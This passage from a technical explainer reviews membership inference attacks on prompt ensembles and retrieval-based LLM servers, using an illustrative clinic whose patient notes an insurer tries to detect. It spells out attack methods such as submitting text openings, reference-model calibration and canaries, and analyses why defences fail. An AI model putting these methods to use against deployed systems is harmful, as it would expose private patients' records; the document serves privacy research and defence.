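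A routine update could remove the uncertainty that the other notes provide. Suppose the clinic replaces the 38-year-old's note with a newer one and leaves the other 63 where they are. An insurer that submitted the original note before the update can submit it again afterwards and subtract one answer from the other. The note's difficulty and the outputs of the 15 unchanged prompts cancel, leaving only the change in one prompt's output, divided by 16. The insurer can do this without knowing any of the other notes.

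### What the theory of bagging covers

Statisticians have combined models in this way since the 1990s. In *bagging*, a developer draws many random samples ("bags") from the training data, trains a model on each and averages the predictions. Leo Breiman proposed it to make predictions more reliable when small changes in the data change a model's predictions a lot. This stability is related to privacy, since membership inference detects the change that one example causes.

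Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved how much stability bagging provides. Their theorem applies to any learning method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, with any data set and any query. Let n be the number of examples and p the probability that a given example is in a random bag. For any threshold t, let r be the share of examples whose removal would change the answer to the query by more than t. Then

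r ≤ p ÷ (4 · (n − 1) · (1 − p) · t²).

If there are 500 examples and each bag contains half of them, at most 25 examples (5%) can change the answer by more than 0.1. This bound is surprisingly strong given that every example is in half of the bags. Soloff and colleagues also showed that nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without assuming more about the learning method.

In a simulation with 500 examples and 200 variables, removing one example often changed the predictions of an ordinary logistic regression far more than those of the bagged version. With 1,000 examples, the ordinary regression was already stable and bagging made little difference.

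The theorem describes an average over all possible bags. With a limited number of bags B, the threshold rises by √((2/B) · ln(4/r′)), where r′ is the additional share of examples that may exceed the threshold. For 16 bags and r′ = 0.05, this term is 0.74, on a scale that ends at 1. Soloff and colleagues used 10,000 bags in their simulations. They acknowledge that matching the stability of the ideal average can take about as many bags as there are examples, which is usually unrealistic.

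Even the ideal version would add little for the clinic. If the clinic filled each prompt with four notes drawn at random from its 64, p would be 1/16, and under the theorem up to six notes could still change an answer by more than 0.05. A much simpler argument already shows that no note can change an answer by more than p, or 0.0625, because only that share of the prompts contains it. For disjoint prompts, this limit is the familiar 1/K.

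The theorem is also mismatched with membership attacks in a more basic way. For a fixed query, it limits how many of the private examples can have much influence on the answer. In a membership attack, the query is itself one of the private examples, and its influence on its own answer matters most. Soloff and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee doesn't cover this case. Their counterexample is a model that memorises its data and returns 1 for any input it has seen and 0 for everything else. After bagging, removing any example from the data set changes the answer to a query about that same example by exactly p. The theorem still holds because only one example has this much influence on any one query.

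A prompted model that recognises a repeated note somewhat resembles this memorising model. Where the theorem applies, it limits how many of the clinic's patients can noticeably affect the answer about somebody else. When the insurer submits a patient's own note, the only remaining limit is p.

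## What happened when prompt ensembles were attacked

In the illustrative model, combining 16 prompts reduced an uncalibrated attacker's AUROC to 0.52. Experiments with real language models have mostly given similar numbers, but one dataset is a clear exception, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Fifty prompts on four tasks

Duan and colleagues had already attacked 50 GPT2-xl prompts one at a time, each containing four examples. They then combined the outputs of all 50 and ran the same attack on the result.

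On all four tasks, and under both rules, the attack did little better than guessing. The probabilities of members and non-members, which had been visibly different for single prompts, became much more alike. Averaging ensembles with more prompts had a lower and less variable AUROC, and 16 prompts were enough to bring the average below 0.55 on every task. For single prompts on sst2, the average had been 0.72.

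Accuracy also went up. The table compares the ensembles' accuracy on test data with the average of the 50 prompts. The last column shows the accuracy of the best of the 50 on the validation data.

| Task | Average prompt | Averaging | Voting | Best prompt (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agnews | 73.4% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 83% |
| cb | 62.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 73% |
| sst2 | 85.4% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 88% |
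| trec | 40.6% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 59% |

A developer who wanted only one prompt would use the best one rather than an average one, and on three of the four tasks the best prompt scores higher than the ensemble. That comparison slightly favors the single prompt, because the researchers had picked the prompts for their scores on the same validation data. The ensemble probably loses little accuracy, but the gain of 5 to 11 percentage points from averaging overstates what a careful developer would get.

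The attack result on cb deserves less weight than the other three. The task has 250 training examples, and the researchers set aside a fifth for validation, leaving 200, exactly the number that 50 prompts with four examples each would use. In the single-prompt attack, the non-members were all the training examples outside the prompt. If the researchers kept that rule for the ensemble, the supposed non-members on cb were in other prompts of the same ensemble, and the AUROC would be near 0.5 whether or not the ensemble reduced leakage. The researchers don't say which examples they used. This matters much less on the other tasks, where the ensemble contains only 200 of several thousand examples.

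Since the defence has no rigorous guarantee, Duan and colleagues suggest differential privacy as the next step. They also encourage developers to run the attack on their own prompts or ensembles before deployment, and to add protection if it succeeds. This test is sensible as long as nobody treats a failed attack as proof of privacy.

To get this protection from 16 prompts, the clinic has to pay for 16 model runs per query and use 64 labelled notes instead of four. It therefore exposes 60 more patients, though to a smaller risk.

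### The same examples in one prompt or ten

A single prompt in these experiments held four examples, while the full ensemble held 200. Some of the protection might come from using more examples rather than from splitting them across prompts, since Wen and colleagues had found that adding examples to a single prompt weakens some attacks.

In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) compared two systems that each used 20 examples. One put all 20 in a single prompt. The other split them across ten prompts, two in each, and combined the answers without adding noise. They used the Repeat attack, which gives the model the opening words of a candidate text and has it complete the rest. In one successful attack, the model was given the opening of a question about a 55-year-old mother's abdominal pain and reproduced the whole question, including a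 blood count.

With the open model LLaMA-8B-Instruct, splitting the examples reduced the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.624 in a test with 40 members and 40 non-members. With 160 non-members, it fell from 0.733 to 0.588. Changing the ratio of members to non-members shouldn't systematically change an AUROC, so the gap between 0.624 and 0.588 gives a rough idea of the noise. Sampling error alone is around 0.06 in the smaller test. The results suggest that splitting helps, but they are too noisy to establish by how much.

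Dilution is also not the only possible cause. In the full method, the server also runs prompts that contain public examples. It groups all the answers by meaning, picks public answers close to the centre of each large group, and has the model choose among them. The noise-free version seems to keep these steps, so the final answer may not closely match anything a private prompt produced. Joo and colleagues say only that combining the answers "possibly" reduces the influence of individual examples, and note that this version has no formal guarantee.

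They also measured answer quality, using GPT-3.5 on medical questions with 100 prompts of four examples each. When they combined answers by their most frequent words and used no public data, GPT-4o rated the results 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for one ordinary four-example prompt. But two of the three measures of word overlap with a doctor's real answer fell, so it is less clear for free text than for classification that an ensemble improves the output.

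### When the server picks examples to suit the query

The prompts so far have been fixed, but Kulkarni and colleagues studied a server that answers questions about documents and chooses new examples for every query. It holds a private collection of texts, each with a question and its answer. When a user submits a text and a question, the server finds the most similar text in the collection and puts it in the prompt, along with its question and answer.

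In this setting, a member is any record in the collection, and members are badly exposed. If the clinic ran such a service and the insurer submitted the 38-year-old's note, the server would almost certainly retrieve that same note. A random choice from the largest collection in the experiments would have about a one in 18,900 chance of picking a given record.

Kulkarni and colleagues designed two attacks, both of which submit only the beginning of a text. The *prediction-only* attack sends it along with the complete question. Suppose the question is what the doctor ordered, and the answer is a chest X-ray. The words "38-year-old with fatigue" don't contain enough information to answer. If the server replies "a chest X-ray" anyway, it has probably retrieved the full note with the answer attached. The attacker tries longer and longer openings and compares each reply with the true answer:

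score = the sum, over all openings tried, of similarity(reply to the first i words, true answer) ÷ i.

Dividing by i gives the shortest openings the most weight. Once an opening is long enough to contain the answer, the model can reply correctly for non-members too.

In the *reference-model* attack, the attacker asks the server to continue the text one word at a time and measures how similar each predicted word is to the true next word. The attacker does the same with a small model on their own computer, where they can also see the probability of each true word. This shows them how similarity relates to probability, which they use to estimate the probabilities that the server hides. The score is the average of the logarithms of these estimates. The attack works only if users control the input format, because otherwise the model would answer the question instead of continuing the text.

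The researchers tested each record twice, once with it in the collection and once without, so the members and non-members were equally difficult. Each prompt held one example. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia articles, SQuADShifts draws on a mixture of sources including Reddit and Amazon reviews, and newsQA uses CNN stories.

The defence is the free-text version of voting described earlier, with one retrieved record in each prompt, so the candidate can be in only one prompt. Five prompts require six model runs per query, because the model also writes a final answer from the most frequent words.

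The table shows the AUROC of the prediction-only attack and, in brackets, the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The attacker has the exact text and tries every possible opening, which can take hundreds of queries per record. The table omits Pythia's results on SQuADShifts and newsQA because the paper prints identical defended figures for both, probably through a copying error.

| Dataset and model | No defence | 2 prompts | 3 prompts | 4 prompts | 5 prompts |
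|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Gemma 2B | 0.873 (10.0%) | 0.524 (1.6%) | 0.550 (3.0%) | 0.539 (4.3%) | 0.570 (4.4%) |
| SQuAD, Pythia 1.4B | 0.875 (12.2%) | 0.504 (1.1%) | 0.554 (2.2%) | 0.553 (2.8%) | 0.518 (1.3%) |
| SQuADShifts, Gemma 2B | 0.867 (10.8%) | 0.547 (2.0%) | 0.562 (4.0%) | 0.598 (3.4%) | 0.538 (3.2%) |
| newsQA, Gemma 2B | 0.894 (24.1%) | 0.697 (25.9%) | 0.628 (15.3%) | 0.576 (10.9%) | 0.546 (8.0%) |

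Only newsQA shows the steady decline expected from dilution. On the other datasets, two prompts remove most of the signal, and adding more doesn't reliably help. On SQuAD with Gemma, the AUROC is highest with five prompts. Sampling error with 1,000 test records is about 0.01, so the rise from 0.524 to 0.570 is probably not due to chance.

One possible explanation is that counting words, unlike averaging, doesn't limit an example's influence to 1/K. The prompts asked for answers of at most ten words, and in a handful of answers that short, most words may occur only once. A word from a single prompt can then still get onto the list of frequent words. How often this happens depends on how many words the server passes on.

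The newsQA row also shows that the AUROC can fall when the TPR does not. Two prompts cut the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.697, but the attack found 25.9% of the members at an FPR of 1%, slightly more than without a defence. These percentages are unstable, because newsQA had only 574 test records and an FPR of 1% corresponds to about six wrongly flagged ones. The undefended attack found 42.9% when it skipped the longest fifth of the openings. Two prompts weakened the attack overall, but there is no good evidence that they protected the most exposed records. Even with five prompts, the attack found eight times as many members as guessing would.

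AUROCs were lower for the larger Gemma 7B, between 0.50 and 0.55 on all three datasets, but there may have been very little leakage for the ensemble to remove, or at least very little that this attack could detect. The paper reports no undefended figures for this model with exact texts. When the attacker had only paraphrased texts, the same attack reached just 0.54 to 0.57 with no defence.

The reference-model attack could detect a lot more. With paraphrased texts, its AUROC on the undefended Gemma 7B was between 0.88 and 0.90, and on newsQA it found 63.9% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Kulkarni and colleagues give no results for this attack against the ensemble. The ensemble would probably give some protection, since a word that only one prompt predicts should usually lose to the words that the others agree on, but its success against the prediction-only attack doesn't establish that.

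The older Repeat attack is also missing from the defended results, although it was sometimes much stronger when the attacker had the exact text. On undefended Pythia with newsQA, it had an AUROC of 0.979 and found 92.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest some simpler defenses. A server can accept the text and the question separately and join them itself, which interferes with the reference-model attack. It can refuse requests for one-word outputs, or reject texts that break off mid-sentence. It can also run the query once without any examples. If the model then reports that information is missing, but gives an informative answer with the examples, the information probably came from a private record.

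### Combining a private model with an ordinary one

An ensemble can also combine different kinds of model. Fu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*, combined a model that had access to private data with one that had none. The private model was Llama-2-7B, either fine-tuned on the data or given a search function. A separate *judge* model received both answers and a measure of each model's confidence. It was instructed to write an accurate new answer without exact quotations or specific details.

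The private model's answer draws on all the private data, and nothing limits how much of that answer the judge passes on, so this is not dilution in the sense of the previous section. In one check, about 20% of the judge's answers matched the private model's, 10% matched the ordinary model's and 70% were mixtures.

The researchers ran seven attacks on the fine-tuned model with trivia questions. The defence reduced the mean AUROC from 0.673 to 0.526 and the mean TPR at an FPR of 1% from 8.3% to 1.6%. Exact matches fell slightly, from 35.6% to 33.2%. The defence was weaker with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.569.

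But the mean AUROC is misleading. One of the seven attacks, which compares the model with a reference model, had an AUROC of 0.23 against the defended system, and Fu and colleagues counted this as a success for the defence. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the attack tends to rank non-members above members. An attacker who noticed this on examples whose membership they knew could reverse the guesses and get 0.77, making this the strongest of the seven attacks. If every AUROC below 0.5 is reversed, the defence lowers the mean only from about 0.69 to 0.61.

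The same attack scored about 0.24 against two unrelated defences, so the strange result may come from how the researchers set up the attack rather than from the judge. The defence did help against the other attacks. For example, the Recall attack's score fell from 0.753 to 0.613, and the share of members it found at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 21.2% to 1.0%. We can learn little from a further test on news classification, because all seven attacks already scored between 0.49 and 0.53 without the defence.

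### Small models and borrowed attacks

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.4 and 8 billion parameters. The main exception is GPT-3.5, on which Joo and colleagues also tested the Repeat attack. It reached an AUROC of 0.592 against the noise-free ensemble. None of the studies tested a prompt ensemble built on a leading model of 2026. Larger models might generalise better from their examples and leak less, as Duan and colleagues suggest, or they might be better at recognising a repeated record.

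The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. Duan and colleagues reused their single-prompt score, Joo and colleagues used an attack that Wen and colleagues had developed for single prompts, and Kulkarni and colleagues ran their prediction-only attack unchanged. None of these attackers compared a candidate's score with the score the same ensemble would return if the candidate were absent from its prompts, or used knowledge of the other prompts. In the illustrative model, making that comparison raised the AUROC against 16 prompts from 0.52 to 0.64, and also knowing the other prompts raised it to 1.00.

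An attacker who knows that the server combines many prompts would also choose different queries. Ordinary attacks submit a real record, and most of the prompts can produce a sensible answer to it even if they don't contain it. *ContextLeak* (2025) instead inserts a canary, an artificial example designed to be easy to detect, and pairs it with a query meant to reveal whether one of the prompts contains it.

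## When the prompts share examples

Duan and colleagues attacked ensembles whose prompts had no examples in common, and the later tests of prompt ensembles also kept the examples separate. A developer with few labelled examples may have to reuse them across prompts. If the clinic has labelled only 20 notes and wants 16 prompts of four notes each, it must fill 64 places by using each note about three times. Sharing can also happen by accident, for example when several notes describe the same patient.

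### One note in several prompts

If the 38-year-old's note is in r of the K prompts, replacing it changes r outputs and moves the average by r/K times the shift in a single prompt's output. Under voting, it can change up to r votes. If the note is in four of 16 prompts, even a 12–4 vote can become a tie.

The other notes still vary from prompt to prompt, and averaging still cancels much of that variation. In the illustrative model, g is the shift in one prompt, σ_b is the spread in difficulty between notes, and σ_w is the spread that the other notes in a prompt cause. The separation between members and non-members becomes

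separation = (r · g/K) ÷ √(σ_b² + σ_w²/K).

A calibrated attacker who can subtract the note's difficulty gets

separation = r · g ÷ (σ_w · √K).

With the same invented values as before (g = 0.2, σ_b = 0.2 and σ_w = 0.1), the AUROCs are as follows.

| Where the note is | Uncalibrated attacker | Calibrated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt, no ensemble | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 1 of 16 prompts | 0.52 | 0.64 |
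| 2 of 16 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

For the calibrated attacker, the break-even point is r = √K. A note in four of the 16 prompts is as exposed as it would be with no ensemble, and a note in more than four is more exposed. The clinic that used each of its 20 notes about three times would still get some protection, with the attacker's AUROC at roughly 0.86.

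The uncalibrated attacker gains much less, because most of the variation in its scores comes from difficulty. Under this attack, the ensemble increases leakage only when the note is in at least 15 of the 16 prompts. A developer who ran only this attack on a fully shared ensemble would see the AUROC rise from 0.74 to 0.76 and could easily miss that a better attacker identifies almost everyone.

### Networks trained on the same data

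The best evidence that combining models can increase leakage comes from ordinary neural networks. In *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021) studied *deep ensembles*, in which a developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their confidence. Every network therefore trains on every example, as when r = K.

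The researchers trained ten networks on each of six image datasets and three tabular datasets, then compared a single network with ensembles of two, five and ten. On some datasets, including handwritten digits and hospital records, the networks rarely disagreed, and combining them didn't change accuracy or leakage much. On the rest, accuracy rose with the size of the ensemble, and so did the AUROC of attacks based on prediction confidence. The attacker in this comparison already knew 80% of the training data, a generous assumption the researchers chose as an upper bound.

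They also ran a calibrated attack, which subtracts the average confidence of networks trained without the candidate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.78% of the members of CIFAR-10 with one network, 2.42% with two, 4.88% with five and 6.56% with ten. The paper gives this rate as "0.1" with no unit, but it must mean 0.1%, because at 10% the attack would be far worse than guessing. The table also covers CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph instead of ten, and three variations on the method.

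| System | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.78% | 0.54% |
| Ten networks, same data, averaged | 6.56% | 5.10% |
| Ten networks, random bags | 1.72% | 4.52% |
| Ten networks, disjoint parts | 6.77% | 5.84% |
| Ten networks, same data, most confident agreeing network | 0.19% | 0.13% |

Rezaei and colleagues traced the increase to agreement among the networks, since more of them classify an image correctly if they trained on it. As an invented example, suppose each network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it classifies an image correctly and 0.1 when it doesn't. All the networks get a certain training image right, but each has a 30% chance of getting a certain new image wrong. An attacker who sees one network's output gets 0.9 for the training image and, 70% of the time, 0.9 for the new one too. Averaged over many networks,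 the training image still gets 0.9, but the new image gets about 0.66. Real networks often miss the same images, which weakens the effect.

To check this explanation, the researchers grouped images by how many of the ten networks classified them correctly. Within most groups, average confidence was nearly the same for members and non-members. The gap appeared only when they combined the groups, because more of the members were in the high-agreement groups. The difference in agreement grew as the networks overfitted, meaning they did better on training data than on new data. Ensembles of networks that had stopped training early leaked less but were also less accurate.

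Duan and colleagues attacked voting using a score equal to the share of prompts that chose the correct label, which is the level of agreement. If the prompts share their examples, a server that publishes vote counts gives the attacker the most useful signal directly.

### Bags, partitions and a repair

Training each network on a random bag of the data reduced leakage a lot on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on CIFAR-100, and it lowered accuracy. More surprisingly, when the networks were trained on disjoint parts of the data, the attack found slightly more members than with fully shared data, even though each example should influence only one network in ten.

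One possible reason is that splitting the data ten ways leaves each network with a tenth of it. A network with less data may fit each example more closely, which would increase the shift that averaging reduces. But other figures in the paper suggest that the networks may have shared more data than the word "partitioning" implies. With ten networks, the partitioned ensemble's confidence differed from the plain ensemble's by an average of only 0.03 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1, while bagging produced a difference of 0.15. With two networks, the difference for partitioning was 0.07, but two networks should produce a smaller difference than ten because each has more of the data.

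Wen and colleagues found that some attacks work better when a prompt contains fewer examples. So the first explanation, if it is right, matters more to a clinic that divides a fixed number of notes into smaller and smaller prompts than to one that keeps four notes in each prompt and labels more notes to fill the new ones.

Rezaei and colleagues propose a fix that changes only the last step. The server still averages the outputs to choose a label, but then returns the confidence of whichever network is most confident in that label. Accuracy stays the same, and the returned number no longer reflects how many networks agreed. With this change, the calibrated attack found only slightly more than the 0.1% of members that guessing would find (last row of the table).

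This may defeat only attacks that use the confidence. The networks still agree more often about their training examples, and an attacker might measure that in another way. Rezaei and colleagues tried two attacks that use only the label. In one, the attacker adds random noise to an image 50 times and counts how often the label changes. This attack usually became weaker as the ensemble grew. In the other, the attacker searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Its AUROC hardly changed, though the researchers warn that a longer search might have done better. The repair doesn't change the labels, so these results apply to it too. They are mildly reassuring, but neither attack was built to detect agreement. The researchers also acknowledge that if the networks themselves are public, an attacker can average the outputs again.

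The repair would also be a bad idea for an ensemble whose prompts have no examples in common. Suppose 15 prompts give "urgent" a probability of 0.80 and the prompt with the 38-year-old's note gives it 0.93. The average is 0.808, but the server would return the highest value, 0.93, which comes from the one prompt whose influence it was supposed to dilute.

*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the search-based defence that Duan and colleagues contrasted with their own. Its networks can share examples, as long as each example is missing from some of them. Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who submits the exact example only once can't do better than guessing. Attackers can get around this by sending several specially altered queries, so Tang and colleagues added a second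 stage, in which a final network learns from the ensemble's answers. The clinic could imitate the first stage if every note were missing from some of its prompts, but the search for a match would probably miss a lightly reworded note.

### Reordering, sampling and retrieval

None of the prompt-ensemble experiments tested shared examples. The claims below about prompts are therefore inferred from the illustrative model and from experiments on trained models, except where a test used prompts.

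A developer might run the same four notes in 16 different orders, because order affects a model's answers. Position also affects how much an example leaks, so averaging over the orders would even out the four notes' exposure, but it wouldn't dilute any of them because every note is in every prompt. Averaging also wouldn't produce the near-perfect AUROC in the first table, because the other three notes are the same in every prompt and their effect doesn't cancel. If half of the variance σ_w² came from the order and half from the choice of notes, the calibrated AUROC would rise from 0.92 to about 0.97.

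Rewording the notes for each prompt probably wouldn't help much. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into the text they used to fine-tune a model. The AUROC was 0.59 for passages that appeared once and 0.90 for those that appeared ten times. Replacing four tokens in each repeated copy lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. Kulkarni and colleagues provide direct evidence from prompts, where their reference-model attack worked well with only a paraphrase of the record.

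A server can also sample many answers from one prompt and return the most common. All the answers depend on the same examples, so this doesn't dilute each example's influence as an ensemble of prompts with different examples would. If the server also returns the share of samples with each label, it reveals roughly the probabilities it was withholding. With 16 samples and a true probability of 0.80, the standard error of that share is 0.1, and the attacker can reduce it by repeating the query.

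Two attacks on training data show how this kind of averaging helps attackers. The attack on an image generator in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) averages its score over random noise and altered versions of each image. This raised the share of members found from 7% to 44% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) samples many continuations of a text's opening and compares them with the real ending. It tends to improve with more samples.

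Retrieval can undo dilution more completely. Kulkarni and colleagues gave each prompt a different neighbour of the query. If a server instead ran a separate search for each prompt, every prompt would contain the same nearest record, which would be the member itself when the attacker submitted one.

Even the rule that each prompt gets different neighbours depends on removing duplicate texts from the data. In the original question-answering datasets, one text can appear with several questions, and the researchers kept only one question per text. Without that step, the nearest neighbours of a text might all be copies of it, one for each prompt. A random division would spread the copies among the prompts, but a similarity search retrieves them together when the attacker queries that text. Nobody has measured how much this would weaken the defence.

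The clinic might also reuse its notes in several products, such as one classifier for urgency and another for the right department. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case with three networks trained to estimate age, gender and race from the same collection of face photographs. The best membership attack on a single network had an AUROC of 0.793, while an attack that used all three outputs had an AUROC of 0.925. The attacker saw each network's output separately, which reveals more than an average would.

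Huang and colleagues also derived how much the leakage overlaps. If k models leak equally and their leakage has a correlation of ρ for every pair, the risk grows by a factor of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · ρ).

Six models with uncorrelated leakage would count as six, but with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 they count as 1.7. Products that perform very different tasks on the same notes are therefore likely to leak more in combination than near-identical products.

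### Near-copies and several records of one person

The 38-year-old may have visited the clinic four times, producing four similar notes that are each in a different prompt. The patient's data would then be in four prompts even though no note is repeated. If each note raised the score as much as an exact copy would, the calibrated AUROC for detecting the patient would be 0.92, as in the first table. A developer who tested the ensemble by removing one note would measure only a quarter of the total shift in the score and get an AUROC of 0.64.

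Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found this kind of discrepancy in trained models. They varied separately whether the training data included the exact record and whether it included near-copies. In an image classifier, the AUROC for detecting the exact image was 0.52, close to guessing, when near-copies were present, and the AUROC for detecting the near-copies was 0.69 when the exact image was absent. The corresponding figures for a language model fine-tuned on news articles were 0.75 and 0.98. Adding near-copies to the image data made the exact record harder to detect and the group easier.

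An insurer usually wants to know whether a person was a patient, and it can learn that from any of the four notes. Near-copies can also mislead the insurer. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, a calibrated attack on the news model wrongly flagged as training data 99.7% of the articles that were absent from that data but had a near-copy in it. If two patients have almost identical notes because a doctor used a template, the insurer could identify the wrong patient.

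Records from the same person can reveal that person's membership even when they aren't near-copies. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model on text from many people and gave the attacker other writing by the same people. For emails, the attack had an AUROC of 0.88. In a news dataset, where each website counted as a person, the researchers added artificial users whose documents all shared a short phrase. The AUROC was 0.77 when each artificial user contributed 100 documents and close to guessing when each contributed five. The lower result is weak reassurance for the clinic, because five notes would be 8% of its 64, while five articles were a tiny part of the news dataset.

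A formal guarantee that covers only single records has the same weakness. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that people who contribute more records then get weaker protection. When Kandpal and colleagues trained on the emails with differential privacy at ε = 2 for each message, the attack on whole users still had an AUROC of 0.65.

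With fixed prompts, the simplest remedy is to put all of a patient's notes in the same prompt. That prompt may leak more than the others, but the patient's notes can't move the average by more than 1/K, however many there are. The clinic can also use only one note per patient. A retrieval server would have to group its records by patient before distributing them among the prompts.

Patient identifiers are a safer basis for this grouping than similar wording. Liu and colleagues removed news articles that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with another article, then retrained the model. Less similar versions stayed in the training data. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, an attack still wrongly flagged 92% of the absent articles as training data when the remaining versions were only 50% to 70% similar.

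## What an AUROC near one half shows and what it hides

In most tests of prompt ensembles, the attack's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. A result in that range can mean that the attack revealed almost nothing about anyone, that it identified one patient in ten with certainty, or that the test was too small or too badly designed to detect a leak.

### A few exposed people among many

Aerni and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd system they call "name and shame". Its designer picks one person in advance, and the system outputs 1 if that person's record is in the private data and 0 if it isn't. The output therefore reveals that person's membership but nothing about anyone else's.

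Suppose the clinic ran this system on its 64 notes and the output named the 38-year-old. An attacker would identify one member with certainty and have to guess about the other 63. The TPR would never exceed the FPR by more than 1/64, or 1.6 percentage points, and the AUROC would be 0.508. With 6,400 notes the AUROC would be 0.5001, although the 38-year-old would be just as exposed.

In general, if an attack identifies a share q of the members with certainty and can only guess about the rest, then

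AUROC = 0.5 + q/2.

An AUROC of 0.55 can therefore mean that one member in ten has no protection at all.

A badly designed prompt ensemble can behave similarly. In an earlier example, the clinic gave one prompt a weight of 0.85 and the other 15 a weight of 0.01 each. With the same invented values as before (a shift of 0.2 in one prompt and a spread of 0.1 from the other notes), a calibrated attacker has an AUROC of 0.92 against the four notes in the heavily weighted prompt and 0.51 against the other 60. Over all 64 notes, the AUROC is 0.53. With equal weights, it would be 0.64 for every note. A developer who looked only at the overall AUROC would choose the uneven weights, which leave four patients as exposed as they would be without an ensemble.

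Trained models also leak more about some training examples than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure an attack's success on each image separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

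Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models to test a defence, so the researchers gave 500 images random wrong labels and used them as canaries. With only 64 models, the attack's success on these canaries came close to its success on the most exposed real image. The 500 most exposed real images are not a good substitute for canaries, because exposure falls quickly after the first few, and the TPR over those 500 was 63%.

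Canaries also changed the ranking of the five defences in the study. One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images. It looked the most private when the researchers attacked ordinary images, but on mislabelled canaries the attack had a TPR of 72%, and the defence ranked second to last for privacy.

Canaries must not resemble each other, because a note about a boat on land, for example, is no longer unusual to a model that has been given many like it. In a prompt with four examples, a mislabelled canary is also a quarter of the evidence about the task. A tester would probably want no more than one canary in each prompt.

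### Measuring each patient's exposure

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured individual exposure on seven medical datasets, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then compared each model's confidence in a record's correct label when the record was in the training data and when it was not. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, the AUROC for that record is

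Φ((μ_in − μ_out) ÷ √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

Each patient's score was the highest score among their records. On all seven datasets, the overall AUROC was close to that of random guessing, yet a small group of patients was highly exposed. The size of this group depended on the model. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had an AUROC of 0.95 or more with a small network, but about one in ten did with a large pretrained network.

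Patients from small groups were often more exposed. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid (US public health insurance for people with low incomes) were more than twice as common in the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. An overall AUROC would not show this because it mostly reflects the common cases.

The clinic could run the same kind of test without training anything. If it labelled another 64 notes, it could build 200 ensembles, each from a random half of the 128 notes, and submit every note to each ensemble. With 16 prompts per ensemble, that takes 409,600 short model runs.

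The result would probably overstate the leakage. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that data sets drawn from the same small pool overlap, so the scores vary less than they would with fresh data. If each data set contains N of the N₊ records in the pool, the variance is multiplied by about 1 − N/N₊. Using half the pool halves the variance, which would turn a true AUROC of 0.64 into a measured 0.69. Dividing the measured variance by the same factor corrects for this, but it overcorrected in some of their tests on census records, because some of the variation there did not come from the choice of records and so had not shrunk.

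### Two attacks with the same area

The AUROC also averages over thresholds, including many that no sensible attacker would use. For example, a hypothetical attack A that recognises 10% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUROC of 0.55. An attack B that does the same with 10% of the non-members also has an AUROC of 0.55.

| FPR | TPR of attack A | TPR of attack B |
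|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 100% |

If the insurer holds 10,000 notes, including all 64 from the prompts, attack A identifies about six patients without wrongly flagging anyone, while attack B can only rule patients out. About 70% of the area under attack A's curve lies at FPRs above 50%, where the insurer would wrongly flag most of the patients whose notes were not in the prompts.

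Carlini and colleagues found a real case of attack B. Their attack ranked images by an image classifier's loss (in effect, by the probability the model gave the correct label). It guessed correctly about 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But only 48% of the 1% of images that looked most like members were members, while the 1% that looked least like members were all non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found no members.

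The same score behaved differently when Duan and colleagues used it against single prompts. On news articles, it found 22% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. Researchers therefore have to measure the shape of the ROC curve on the system itself. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues also ask them to publish the whole curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the region of low FPRs.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

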